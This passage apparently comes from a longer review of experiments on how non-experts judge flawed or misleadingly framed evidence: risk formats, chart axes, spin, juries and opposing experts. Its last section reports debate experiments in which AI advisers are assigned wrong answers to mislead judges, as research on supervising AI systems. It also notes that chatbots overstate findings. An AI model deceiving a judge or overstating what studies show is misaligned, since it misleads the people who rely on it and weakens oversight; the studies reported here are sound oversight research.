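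A study of school advice also found a gap between how people judged evidence and how they used it. In *When and why do people act on flawed science?*, Michal, Zhong and Shah (2021) gave 87 students two invented news articles about ways to improve learning. One recommended exercising while studying a language, and the other recommended tidy classrooms. They planted flaws in both. In the tidy-classroom study, for example, half of the pupils had come from a maths lesson and half from an English lesson before they all took a maths exam.

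About half of the students mentioned this confound in their written explanations, so they did better than the mock jurors. The students needed only experience of school to see why a maths lesson might help with a maths exam, whereas the flaws in the children's memory study were further from jurors' experience.

On a five-point scale, students rated the evidence for tidy classrooms at 2.6 and the evidence for exercise at 3.3. But when Michal and colleagues asked how likely they would be to use each idea as teachers, based on the study, the students gave tidy classrooms 3.9 and exercise 3.3. They preferred the idea with the weaker evidence because they found it more plausible. In a second experiment, which added articles on virtual reality and on naps at school, plausibility again mattered more than evidence.

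A teacher could defend that choice, because tidying a room takes little effort and a bad study supporting an idea isn't evidence against the idea. But the choice means a reader who correctly spots a flawed claim may still act on it if it fits what she already believes.

Michal and colleagues designed the experiment to test the effect of anecdotes. Earlier research had found that a personal story made people less likely to notice flaws in a study. In this experiment, each student read one article with such a story and one without. The stories had no significant effect on ratings of the evidence or on willingness to use the idea.

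### Predicting which findings will replicate

Plausibility can also be a useful cue. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to read short, plain-language descriptions of 27 well-known studies and say whether they thought each finding would replicate. Other scientists had already repeated all the studies, and 14 of the findings had held up.

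Participants who weren't shown how strong the original evidence was were right 59 per cent of the time. Someone who always answered yes would have scored 52 per cent. Participants who also saw the strength of the evidence were right 67 per cent of the time. The researchers gave this second group the Bayes factor, a measure of how much more likely the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't, and translated it into phrases such as "moderate evidence".

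The group's predictions were more accurate when its members agreed. Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, a summary of the results, sorts the findings by how confident participants were that each would replicate. Nine of the ten findings that participants most expected to replicate did, and all four that they most doubted failed. Participants were divided on the other 13, of which five replicated.

Laypeople were also optimistic. In Social Science Space's interview *What Does It Mean If the Public is Decent at Predicting Replication?* (2020), Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou said that participants expected about 75 per cent of the findings to replicate. If that figure also holds for the people who read only descriptions, an accuracy of 59 per cent means that they caught only about a third of the findings that failed and wrongly doubted about a sixth of those that held up. That is a sensitivity of roughly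 0.5, about half that of the hypothetical Reader A. The researchers' own signal detection analysis confirmed that participants had some real ability to tell the two groups of findings apart.

Participants did well partly because surprising findings tend to fail to replicate. Hoogeveen and Sarafoglou mention a study in which people supposedly became less religious after looking at a picture of Rodin's sculpture *The Thinker*. Common sense is a reasonable guide to claims like that, but it is much less useful against misleading framing, which typically leads people to a conclusion they find easy to believe, such as that a charge takes ten minutes or a scan saves lives.

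The descriptions also mattered, because people who knew the field had worked out what each study did and rewritten it for laypeople, without trying to promote it. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022) tested laypeople without that help in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*. They paid 405 online workers to read the abstract and part of the methods from 89 psychology papers, of which 36 had replicated.

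The workers took the task seriously, and 92 per cent of their answers about how many people had taken part in a study were correct. But their average prediction for each of the 89 papers was that it would probably replicate, so they were right about only 40 per cent of them. Optimism explains the low score, but the workers also showed no discernment, since the papers they trusted more were no more likely to replicate.

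Readers gave more credit to papers they found easy to follow, although those papers were, if anything, less likely to hold up.

| How well readers felt they understood the abstract | Average predicted chance of replication | Share that replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 61% | 52% |
| Could make a rough guess | 65% | 44% |
| Had a general idea | 70% | 41% |
| Clearly | 74% | 32% |

The fall in the last column is weak and could be due to chance when each paper counts once. The rise in trust is clearer and would help an advocate who writes well.

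It is hard to tell how much of the difference between the two studies is due to the experts' descriptions. Wang and colleagues point out that the papers in their study were harder to judge, since researchers predicting the same replications were right only 58 per cent of the time. Over half of Hoogeveen's participants were first-year psychology students, who may read such material better than the average online worker. Wang and colleagues also suspect that a journal's original text looks more rigorous than a plain summary.

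Training in research doesn't always help people judge which claims will replicate. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, groups of beginners and groups of more experienced participants discussed claims from early pandemic research before giving their final judgements. Scientists then retested 29 of the claims. Beginners had classified 69 per cent correctly and experienced participants 61 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

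### Choosing an adviser

A layperson can choose someone else to judge a claim for her. In *Identify the Expert*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this in preregistered experiments on economics. They recruited 600 people, representative of England and Wales in age and sex, and split them into three groups of 200. Each participant answered ten two-option questions and saw two computerised advisers' recommendations.

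One adviser, the Expert, always gave the answer that academic economists agreed on. The other, the Populist, gave the most popular answer among 120 members of the public, and was right on four questions out of ten. Participants knew how both advisers worked but not which was which. They then chose one to answer all the questions for them, and earned £3.15 for choosing the Expert or £1.05 for choosing the Populist.

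| What participants saw when choosing | Chose the Expert | Chose the Expert when the answers shown matched the Populist's more often |
|---|---|---|
| Their own answers | 32.5% | 17% |
| Their own answers and how many were right | 42% | 39% |
| Another person's answers and how many were right | 34% | 33% |

All three groups would have done better by tossing a coin. In the first group, 85 per cent of those who agreed with one adviser more than the other chose that adviser. Choosing this way works well only for people who already know the subject, and these participants got just over half of the questions right. On one question their average confidence was over 80 per cent, but fewer than 30 per cent answered correctly. Given such beliefs, choosing the Populist made sense. Alysandratos and colleagues used each person's stated confidence to calculate which adviser that person should choose,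 and the result was the Expert for only 57 of the 200 people in the first group.

The other two groups had enough information to work out which adviser was the Expert. For example, a participant might learn that she got four questions right, and that she agreed with one adviser on four questions and with the other on eight. Because the Expert is always right, he must have agreed with her exactly four times, so he is the first adviser. Working this out requires no knowledge of economics and doesn't depend on how confident she was. But even when the two advisers had different numbers of matches, only 46 per cent of the people who saw their own scores chose the Expert. Showing participants someone else's answers, to remove any reluctance to admit their own mistakes, did not help.

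The finding extends Levy's argument that people can only build on trust they already have. Participants used their own opinions to decide whom to trust, and most didn't revise those opinions when their scores showed how little they knew.

Alysandratos and colleagues deliberately left out names, credentials and reasons, so participants had almost none of the evidence on Goldman's list. They compare this to social media, where readers often see little besides opinions. A novice who could see that one adviser was a professor of economics might well have chosen better. But credentials would not help a novice detect a real economist who presented facts selectively.

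## Experiments on misleading presentation of true findings

In these experiments, researchers give two groups the same finding presented in two ways, so any difference in what the groups conclude, beyond chance, comes from the presentation. When researchers test whether people notice flaws, they instead change the study and keep the rest of the account the same.

These experiments measure how much a presentation changes people's judgments, which is only indirect evidence of whether they detect misleading framing. A reader who spots a flattering figure and discounts it will show no change in judgment, and neither will a reader who wasn't paying attention.

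### One benefit in several formats

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review of experiments, gives the example of an osteoporosis drug. Of every 100 people who don't take the drug, 10 break a hip within three years, compared with 5 of every 100 who do. The table compares this drug with an invented one that prevents a much rarer injury.

| | Osteoporosis drug | Invented drug |
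|---|---|---|
| Risk without the drug | 10 in 100 | 10 in 10,000 |
| Risk with the drug | 5 in 100 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Relative risk (risk with the drug divided by risk without) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative risk reduction | 50% | 50% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 5 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Number needed to treat to prevent one injury | 20 | 2,000 |

Both makers could truthfully advertise that their drug "cuts the risk by 50 per cent". If each drug also gave one patient in 100 a stomach ulcer, the first would prevent five fractures for every ulcer it caused, while the second would cause 20 ulcers for every injury it prevented. A buyer who knows only the relative figure can't weigh a drug's benefit against its harm.

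A Cochrane review pooled 35 studies of statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions. People found a relative risk reduction more persuasive than the equivalent absolute reduction by 0.66 standard deviations, which means the average person shown the relative figure was more persuaded than about three-quarters of those shown the absolute one. People understood the two formats about equally well, although that estimate was imprecise. Health professionals and consumers responded similarly.

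Some individual studies found much larger gaps. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1993 study by David Malenka and colleagues in which 57 per cent of patients chose a medicine when they read its relative benefit, compared with 15 per cent when they read its absolute benefit. In a 2011 trial by Thomas Perneger and Thomas Agoritsas, 94 per cent of doctors agreed that a drug was effective when they read the relative fall in deaths. The figure was 68 per cent for doctors who read the absolute fall, and 52 per cent for those who read the same change as an absolute rise in survival.

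*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), the most recent review of lay readers, covers 101 studies. It rates the evidence as strong that relative differences make a treatment seem more effective, and as moderate to strong that they make people more inclined to act. It records whether impressions grew but does not judge whether they became more accurate. A reader could underrate a drug after seeing its benefit given as "five percentage points", or overrate it after seeing "50 per cent".

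Farmer and colleagues point out that absolute figures can sound more alarming than percentages, as when "unemployment rises by 0.1 per cent" becomes "unemployment rises by 18,000". An advocate can therefore use whichever format suits the case, such as relative figures for a drug's benefits and absolute figures for its side effects. Readers who are given the risks both with and without the drug can work out the relative and absolute differences themselves.

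### Guessing the missing number

In March 2019 Farmer and colleagues tested the two formats in a live BBC News story reporting that people who ate more mushrooms were less likely to have mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory and thinking. Some visitors read that eating more than two portions a week lowered the chances by 50 per cent. Others read that about 9 in 100 people who ate that much had the diagnosis, compared with 19 in 100 who ate less than one portion. The analysis covers 1,093 readers who followed a link below the story to a survey.

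The researchers asked 189 readers of the relative version to estimate the two absolute risks. The median guesses, 17 and 9 in 100, were almost right, but only because individual errors cancelled out; 97 per cent of these readers were wrong. Their guesses for the higher risk were off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 for readers of the absolute version, who only had to remember the number. Education made no significant difference to the guesses, but four-fifths of all the participants had a degree, so a difference would be hard to detect.

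Readers of both versions found the story equally easy to understand, unless the survey first asked those who read the version with only relative risks what the absolute risks were. Those readers then rated the story harder to understand. The question seems to have made them notice that they didn't know the absolute risks, and ordinary news readers aren't asked it.

Both versions, including the absolute one, stated that eating mushrooms "lowered the chances" of impairment, but the original study had only compared people who ate different amounts. Those who ate more may have been healthier for other reasons.

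### Professionals and the wrong base

Knowing the base rate (the risk without treatment) doesn't guarantee a correct reading either. Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, gave 101 Brazilian dentists a scenario about gum disease. Without treatment, 4 patients in 100 would lose several teeth. Treatment reduced this to 3, and treatment with antibiotics to 2. The dentists had to say how many patients in 100 each treatment would save from losing several teeth. The correct answers were one and two.

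Only 31 per cent of the dentists who saw absolute numbers got both answers right, compared with 25 per cent of those who saw reductions of 25 and 50 per cent. Many in the relative group answered 25 and 50, as though all 100 patients would have lost teeth without treatment. Common wrong answers in the absolute group were 97 and 98, because those dentists counted every patient who kept their teeth as helped by the treatment. Overestimates of 20 patients or more were more common with relative figures (69 per cent) than with absolute ones (45 per cent). The groups didn't differ significantly in how strongly they would recommend antibiotics, and the absolute group rated the treatments as more effective, contrary to the pooled results.

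Doctors can also be misled by a measure that doesn't show whether a test saves lives. In 2012 Odette Wegwarth and colleagues published a survey of 412 American primary care physicians, who read about hypothetical cancer screening tests. One test raised five-year survival from 68 to 99 per cent, an increase that lead time and overdiagnosis could produce without saving anyone. Another reduced cancer deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people. The physicians recommended the first test 69 per cent of the time and the second 23 per cent.

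Part of that gap may reflect the size of the numbers, since a rise of 31 points looks more impressive than a fall of 0.4 in 1,000. The physicians' answers to direct questions are clearer evidence of confusion. When asked what proves that screening saves lives, 76 per cent accepted better survival rates and 81 per cent accepted lower death rates, a difference that could easily be chance. Almost half also counted finding more cancers as proof. A woman who asked her own doctor about Komen's advertisement might therefore have come away more convinced by it.

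### Charts that exaggerate

A bar chart shows quantities as lengths, so readers expect its axis to start at zero. If one battery takes 52 minutes to charge and another takes 50, an axis that starts at 48 makes the first bar twice as tall as the second, even though the numbers on the axis are correct. Designers call this a truncated axis.

In five experiments published in 2021, Brenda Yang and colleagues found that people judged the same differences to be larger when a bar graph's axis was truncated. About 84 per cent of participants showed the effect, and it persisted after the researchers explained it. Better graph readers were no less susceptible. Doctoral students in quantitative subjects were also misled, though slightly less than humanities doctoral students when neither group was warned.

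In 2020, Michael Correll and colleagues tested charts with visual cues warning that the axis didn't start at zero. Viewers still saw the differences as larger than when the axis did start at zero. Correll's team doesn't conclude that designers should always start at zero, because that can hide a change that matters. For example, a dangerous fever would look like a small change on a temperature chart that started at 0°C.

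It is less certain that these impressions become beliefs. In a 2022 trial, Jan Driessen and colleagues showed people a line chart with a short description of its subject. The chart had either an ordinary or a truncated axis. Truncating the axis had no significant effect on people's opinion of the trend or their estimates of the increase, but the chart's subject did affect their opinions. Yang's participants had instead judged how different two bars looked, which is closer to perception. Readers who have labels and a familiar subject may correct for the distortion when they need an actual figure, but one trial with no significant effect is weak evidence that they usually do.

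Pictures can also leave out the base rate. A chart of a 10 per cent risk might show ten coloured figures among 90 white ones, or only the ten coloured figures. Benda and colleagues found five experiments comparing the two kinds of chart, and in all of them people saw larger differences between risks when the chart showed only those affected. Showing only those affected is a boundary choice, and a reader who has learned to check where the axis starts would find nothing wrong with the chart.

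Truncated axes may not be the main way that charts mislead in practice. In 2023 Maxim Lisnic and colleagues examined charts posted on Twitter during the covid pandemic. They found that breaking design rules was not the main problem, because posters could support a mistaken argument with an accurately drawn chart, for example by choosing a convenient time period. The study didn't test readers, but it suggests that teaching people about axes addresses the easier part of the problem.

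### Spin in research reports

In medical research, spin means reporting a trial so that a treatment looks beneficial although the main result didn't show a benefit, or so that readers overlook that result. Researchers might, for instance, stress an improvement in one subgroup of patients or on a secondary measure. Like misleading framing, spin can come from honest enthusiasm as well as deliberate distortion. In 2010, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined 72 randomised trials whose main results were not statistically significant. They found spin in the conclusions of 58 per cent of the abstracts, which doctors often read instead of the whole paper.

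Boutron and colleagues then tested the effect of spin on 300 clinicians, in a trial published in 2014. They took abstracts of cancer trials that contained spin and rewrote them without it. Each clinician read one version of one abstract and rated how beneficial the treatment was, from 0 to 10. The average was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, even though clinicians who read the spun version thought the trial was slightly less rigorous. They were also more interested in reading the full article.

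Spin affected lay readers more. In 2019 Boutron and colleagues reported three trials, each with 300 patients and carers. Participants read a news story either with its original spin or with the spin removed, then rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to help patients.

| Research in the news story | With spin | Without spin |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Early trials in people, without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 |
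| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 |

The effect on these readers was two to three times as large as the effect on clinicians, but clinicians' training may not explain the difference. The clinicians read abstracts about their own field, which usually still included the disappointing result, while the patients read journalism. Even without spin, readers overestimated treatments tested only in animals or the laboratory, rating them above the middle of the scale although most such treatments never reach patients.

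### Sweeping sentences and easy texts

Linguists call a sentence like "This drug improves memory" a generic, a general statement in the present tense with no word such as "some" or "most" to limit it. "Charges in ten minutes" is similar. A trial might have found only that the drug improved memory among 60 healthy students, and the reader has to decide how much further the sentence applies.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees to rate 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". On a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", participants rated generics as applying more widely than past-tense versions by 0.36 points and more widely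 than hedged versions by 0.30 points. They also found the past-tense versions very slightly more credible than the generics.

Psychologists and biomedical researchers read generics more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points. Experts in the humanities and other distant fields didn't. Scientists from other fields fell in between, but there were too few to be sure of a difference. Peters and colleagues infer that knowledge of the field, rather than education in general, makes readers cautious. The experts might also have been cautious because they already knew some of the findings and their weaknesses. The researchers didn't establish how broadly each finding applied, so the experiment doesn't show which group was right.

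The researchers also put the same questions to two 2025 chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in 50 separate chats each. Both rated generics as more widely applicable and more credible than laypeople did. Asked how best to report a significant result, 64 per cent of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and only 6 per cent chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52 per cent of its chats, and often said it would be clearer to non-experts. Peters and colleagues cite earlier research which found that chatbots often turn qualified findings into generics when summarising papers. A layperson who asks a chatbot to explain a study may therefore get a broader claim than the scientists made, in the form that laypeople interpret most broadly.

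*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) summarises experiments in which laypeople read arguments for medical claims, written either with many technical terms or with those terms translated into everyday words. Readers of the easy version agreed with the claim more, were more confident in their own verdict and were less interested in consulting an expert. The claims were equally complex in both versions, so the readers had mistaken understanding the text for being able to judge the claim.

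This easiness effect also occurs with real journalism, and even when the text comes from an obviously untrustworthy source. Telling readers that a topic is complex or controversial reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. The effect weakens a novice's best defence, which is asking an expert, because someone who feels that she has understood a battery advertisement has little reason to ask the neighbour who designs batteries.

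Readers may be more cautious when they disagree with a text. Scharrer and colleagues gave four texts on the causes of climate change to 43 German students who firmly believed that humans are responsible. Easy wording affected the students' judgement only when a text supported what they already believed. The sample was small, and all the students held the same view on the one subject tested.

### Spotting manipulation and spotting falsehood

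Most tests of whether people can recognise misinformation use false headlines. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test*, for example, measures veracity discernment, the ability to tell real news from fake. In *Misleading But Not Fake*, Said, Maertens and colleagues (2025) introduced a separate test, the Manipulative Online Content Recognition Inventory, which measures the ability to tell misleading content from neutral content. They developed it in four studies, the largest with 19,773 people, covering 12 European countries.

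They found that susceptibility to misleading content and susceptibility to false content are related but psychologically distinct. A reader who does well on fake headlines may therefore not do equally well on true but misleading statements, and a course that improves one skill may not improve the other. The new test predicted people's ability to identify misleading content much better than other known predictors of susceptibility did.

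A high score didn't necessarily make people more selective about what they shared. In the 2023 version of the paper, Maertens, Said and colleagues reported that people who resisted manipulation were less willing to share or answer both manipulative and neutral posts, even though they could tell the two apart. Burkhardt, Antes and Said, in *Understanding sharing behavior on social media platforms*, then observed 447 Germans on a mock social network and found no overall link between test scores and sharing misleading posts. More than half of the participants shared nothing at all, which would hide a link. Among those who shared something, high scorers shared fewer manipulative posts, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

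The inventory tests whether people recognise manipulative online content, which they can sometimes identify from its tone. A figure such as "ten minutes" or "0.26 millilitres of water" contains no such clue, so good scores on this test probably overestimate how well people would do with technical claims.

### Why numeracy and training help only in part

A numerate reader who knows the base rate can turn a relative risk into an absolute one. Many people can't, and in Malenka's study only 28 per cent of patients who had both figures identified the absolute benefit. Arithmetic doesn't help when the base rate is missing, as it was for the BBC's readers, and it doesn't show whether the measure suits the question. Wegwarth's physicians could presumably all subtract 68 from 99, but those who took the difference as proof of lives saved were missing a fact about how survival rates work.

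Confidence with numbers can also make people easier to mislead. In *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?*, researchers showed 900 adults in Singapore false claims about covid vaccines or genetically modified food. Some versions had a formal tone and invented statistics, which made them slightly more credible. People who rated themselves as good with numbers were more likely to see the vaccine as risky after reading the statistical version, but only if it didn't also accuse the authorities of censorship. The researchers call that result provisional. Because it concerns self-rated skill and false claims, actual numeracy might still protect readers against true findings presented misleadingly.

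Whether people want to use their skills also matters. In *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*, Roozenbeek, Maertens and colleagues (2022) studied 2,622 Americans and found that partisanship and myside bias, the habit of favouring evidence for one's own side, explained susceptibility better than analytical thinking did. Someone who can calculate a number needed to treat may never do it for a drug she already believes in.

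### After a single reading

Most of these experiments showed each person one version of a claim and asked for an opinion soon afterwards. That opinion could fade within a week or become a belief that the person later repeats to friends. Advocates also repeat their claims, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to judge a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before. The researchers in Singapore suggest that small effects like those they found may accumulate.

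Outside the laboratory, patients often hear more than one version. Someone deciding whether to take a drug may hear the relative benefit on television and the absolute benefit from a pharmacist, or read the risks with and without the drug in a table on a leaflet. Experiments that give each group a single format can't show which version would influence patients more, or whether the second would reverse the effect of the first. To find out, researchers would have to vary how often people see a claim, show some of them a rival presentation, and question them again weeks later.

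They would also have to record what people do. None of the 83 comparisons in the Cochrane review measured behaviour, and agreeing that an imaginary drug is effective has no consequences for the participant. The BBC experiment used a real story and real readers, but it ended with a survey directly below the article, so it can't show whether anyone remembered the 50 per cent a month later or bought more mushrooms because of it.

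## Experiments with opposing experts, cross-examination and debate

Courts, parliaments and newspapers usually let the other side reply, in the hope that each side will reveal what the other would rather hide. A competitor, for example, could tell the battery buyer that a ten-minute charge only reaches 50 per cent. Economists have worked out when a competitor would reveal such facts, and psychologists and AI researchers have tested whether novices make good use of what an opponent tells them.

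### When a rival has reason to speak

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether parties competing to sway a decision with verifiable information will reveal everything relevant to it. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what information exists and what each party wants may not need the competition, because she can infer from a lone party's silence what it is hiding, as in unravelling. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, but it can make up for her lack of knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

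*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates the condition under which all the information comes out, which is that at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is. A fact missing from an advertisement will therefore reach the buyer only if someone knows it and wants her to know it. A rival maker whose battery charges fully in thirty minutes would gladly tell her that the advertised one needs forty more minutes after the first ten. But if both batteries slow down equally in the cold, neither maker gains by mentioning winter, and she may not hear about it from either. Fusion researchers may share an interest of this kind. Steven Krivit, who objected to how people described ITER's tenfold gain, is a journalist, and a competing fusion project would have had little reason to draw attention to how much electricity such machines use.

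Competition can even make companies reveal less. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two drug companies whose drugs each work for 20 per cent of patients. Each company can publish nothing or publish a test that shows each patient whether its drug will work for her. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy only a drug that is more likely than not to work, so they buy nothing unless a company publishes a test.

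| Share of all patients who buy a company's drug | Rival keeps quiet | Rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps quiet | 25% | 40% |
| Company publishes | 20% | 34% |

A drug company sells more by not publishing, whatever its rival does, because publishing tells most patients that its drug won't help them. Both companies therefore publish nothing and each sells to 25 per cent of patients, although each would sell to 34 per cent if both published. This problem disappears if each company can test the other's drug, since each would gladly publish the other's failures. A battery maker can run such a test by buying a competitor's car and charging it in a cold room. But no competitor can measure the electricity that Google's data centres use, so a rival chatbot company could only criticise the figures Google chose to publish.

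Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when opponents speak in turn, each may withhold a damaging fact it would like known, because raising it would provoke further revelations. Their model assumes that nobody can hide a fact among many useless ones and that the audience makes full use of whatever it hears. Experiments with mock jurors test the second assumption.

### Cross-examination and opposing experts

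In 2015 Jacqueline Austin and Margaret Bull Kovera reported that cross-examination, one of the two safeguards that the US Supreme Court counted on, could educate mock jurors about a missing control group. Mock jurors find that flaw the easiest to see even without cross-examination.

In 2019 the same two researchers, Austin now publishing as Jacqueline Austin Chorn, tested cross-examination on harder flaws. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes the experiment, in which 192 mock jurors heard a psychologist testify about an intelligence test. In some versions the test was less reliable, or the psychologist had known what result to expect when she gave it. The cross-examination covered these points. In one version the psychologist admitted that her expectations could have made the test invalid, because she had tested only children whom school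 officials thought might need remedial classes. The questioning did not help jurors judge the test's quality. Chorn and Kovera acknowledge that their cross-examination may have been poor, though they found it hard to see what else a lawyer could have asked.

Opposing experts have done little better. In Lora Levett and Kovera's 2008 experiment, the opposing expert's criticism of a missing control group seemed to sharpen participants' judgement, but he mainly made them more sceptical of all expert testimony. In signal detection terms, this is a shift in bias. Participants convicted more often when a prosecution expert opposed the defence's expert, whether or not he discussed the defence expert's methods. According to Palo Alto University's summary of later work, opposing experts have not helped jurors with confounds.

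Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, had 192 students listen to two opposing experts and then deliberate in 32 juries of six. The plaintiff said that industrial chemicals at work had given him colon cancer. One expert had found that the chemicals caused cancer in rats, and the other had found no such link. For half of the participants, the first expert's study was sound and the second's was flawed, and for the rest it was the reverse. The flawed study had no control group, gave the rats the chemicals in a less realistic way and had not been peer reviewed.

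Every jury heard lawyers attack both experts over their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half of the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study. After deliberating, jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the credibility of the expert with the stronger study at 5.1 out of 6 and the other expert at 3.5. Jurors who had heard only the personal attacks gave them 4.8 and 4.4. Pointing out the flaws widened the gap between the experts without lowering the better one's rating, whereas Levett and Kovera found general scepticism.

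Deliberation made jurors more confident in the verdict that the sound study supported, when they had heard about the flaws. Without that information, jurors who don't enjoy demanding mental work tended to become less accurate as they talked, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the better-supported verdict, and the rest chose the other one or ran out of time.

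Juries that spent more of their discussion on credentials and fees were more likely to decide correctly, even though the researchers had made sure that neither expert had an advantage in either. Jurors who already favoured the sound expert seem to have used these points to win over jurors who found the science unpersuasive. Still, four-fifths of what jurors said about the experts concerned the research.

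In this experiment, lawyers criticised only the weaker study. Real lawyers attack whatever the other side presents, and the attorneys in Kovera's earlier research questioned sound studies as often as flawed ones. Jurors who hear a lawyer point out a study's faults still have to decide whether those faults matter. The students who heard only one expert's study criticised had an easier task.

### Two debaters and a judge

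In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person who could not have answered it decides which has won. The proposal rests on the idea that telling a lie convincingly is harder than refuting one. Tests of the proposal include some of the most direct experiments on novices and opposing experts.

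Debate experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The researchers tell the adviser which of two answers to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. The judge knows the adviser may be defending the wrong answer and must choose between the two. General suspicion can't raise her score, because a judge who distrusts every adviser can only guess.

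Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not, so general knowledge was almost no help. In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, up to 250 of them quoted from the story. The software highlighted real quotations, so the judge knew they were word for word. She could ask questions and end the debate whenever she liked, but lost a little of her score for every extra round.

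Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 52 per cent of the errors after consultancies, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, which is close to what a selective advocate does. In 46 per cent of the errors after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in a third the judge had stopped too early. Some errors can fall into both groups. Replacing the human experts with GPT-4 removed the advantage of debate, possibly because that model was not yet good enough at deceiving a judge or exposing deception.

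Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results with AI debaters on questions from the same collection. They had the model draft 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked those that matched, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. Khan and colleagues expected people who had read the whole story to score at least 89 per cent. The 21 judges were selected from an original 30 for the quality of their explanations and how well they agreed with each other, so they were probably better at judging than the average newspaper reader.

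Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the debaters were, this time with AI judges. Judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when two opposing debaters were, because persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. The opposing debaters were copies of the same model, so this result applies to disputes between equally skilled opponents. A large company and its critics may not be equally skilled. Levy worried that industry spokesmen would be smoother debaters than scientists because they rehearse and scientists don't.

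### Judges with opinions of their own

People are more likely to have opinions about covid than about an obscure science-fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific mainstream on covid and 34 who were sceptical of it. Each judged several claims, such as that home-made cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. The judges could ask questions of the AI advisers, which had reference sources to cite.

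Judges' accuracy rose from 63 to 70 per cent after debates and slipped from 61 to 60 per cent after consultancies. Beforehand, the mainstream group was right 64 per cent of the time and the sceptics about 61 per cent, so a broadly correct view of the pandemic did little to help judges assess particular claims. The mainstream group's accuracy fell from 63 to 56 per cent after consultancies but rose from 64 to 71 per cent after debates. The sceptics improved with both formats, and did five points better after debates than after consultancies, but that difference could easily be chance.

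Single advisers, who were articulate and had sources to cite, could persuade judges of both true and false answers. Among judges who started out wrong, 75 per cent changed to the right answer when the adviser argued for it, while 51 per cent of those who started out right changed to the wrong answer when the adviser argued for that. The judges could therefore tell a true case from a false one to some extent.

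Judges were less accurate after debates in which the debaters had no documents, although they were also less accurate beforehand. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. About half of the participants started with a false belief about their subject, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific question, relying on what the model already knew. Judges' accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after a debate and went from 51 to 49 per cent after a consultancy. The improvement after debate was unlikely to be due to chance, but fewer than a hundred people judged those debates, and 58 per cent is not reliably better than guessing.

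Judges in another group discussed the debate with a few others afterwards. Their accuracy stayed at about 62 per cent, whereas deliberation had helped Salerno's juries when a lawyer named the flaws. Discussion seems to help only if someone taking part has sound information to share. Across the debates in both groups, judgments made with at least 85 per cent confidence were right three-quarters of the time, but only about a quarter of judgments were that confident.

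In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to every question, knew that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Their final answers were right 73 or 74 per cent of the time, depending on the group. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time, so the freelancers would have done as well by accepting its answers without any research.

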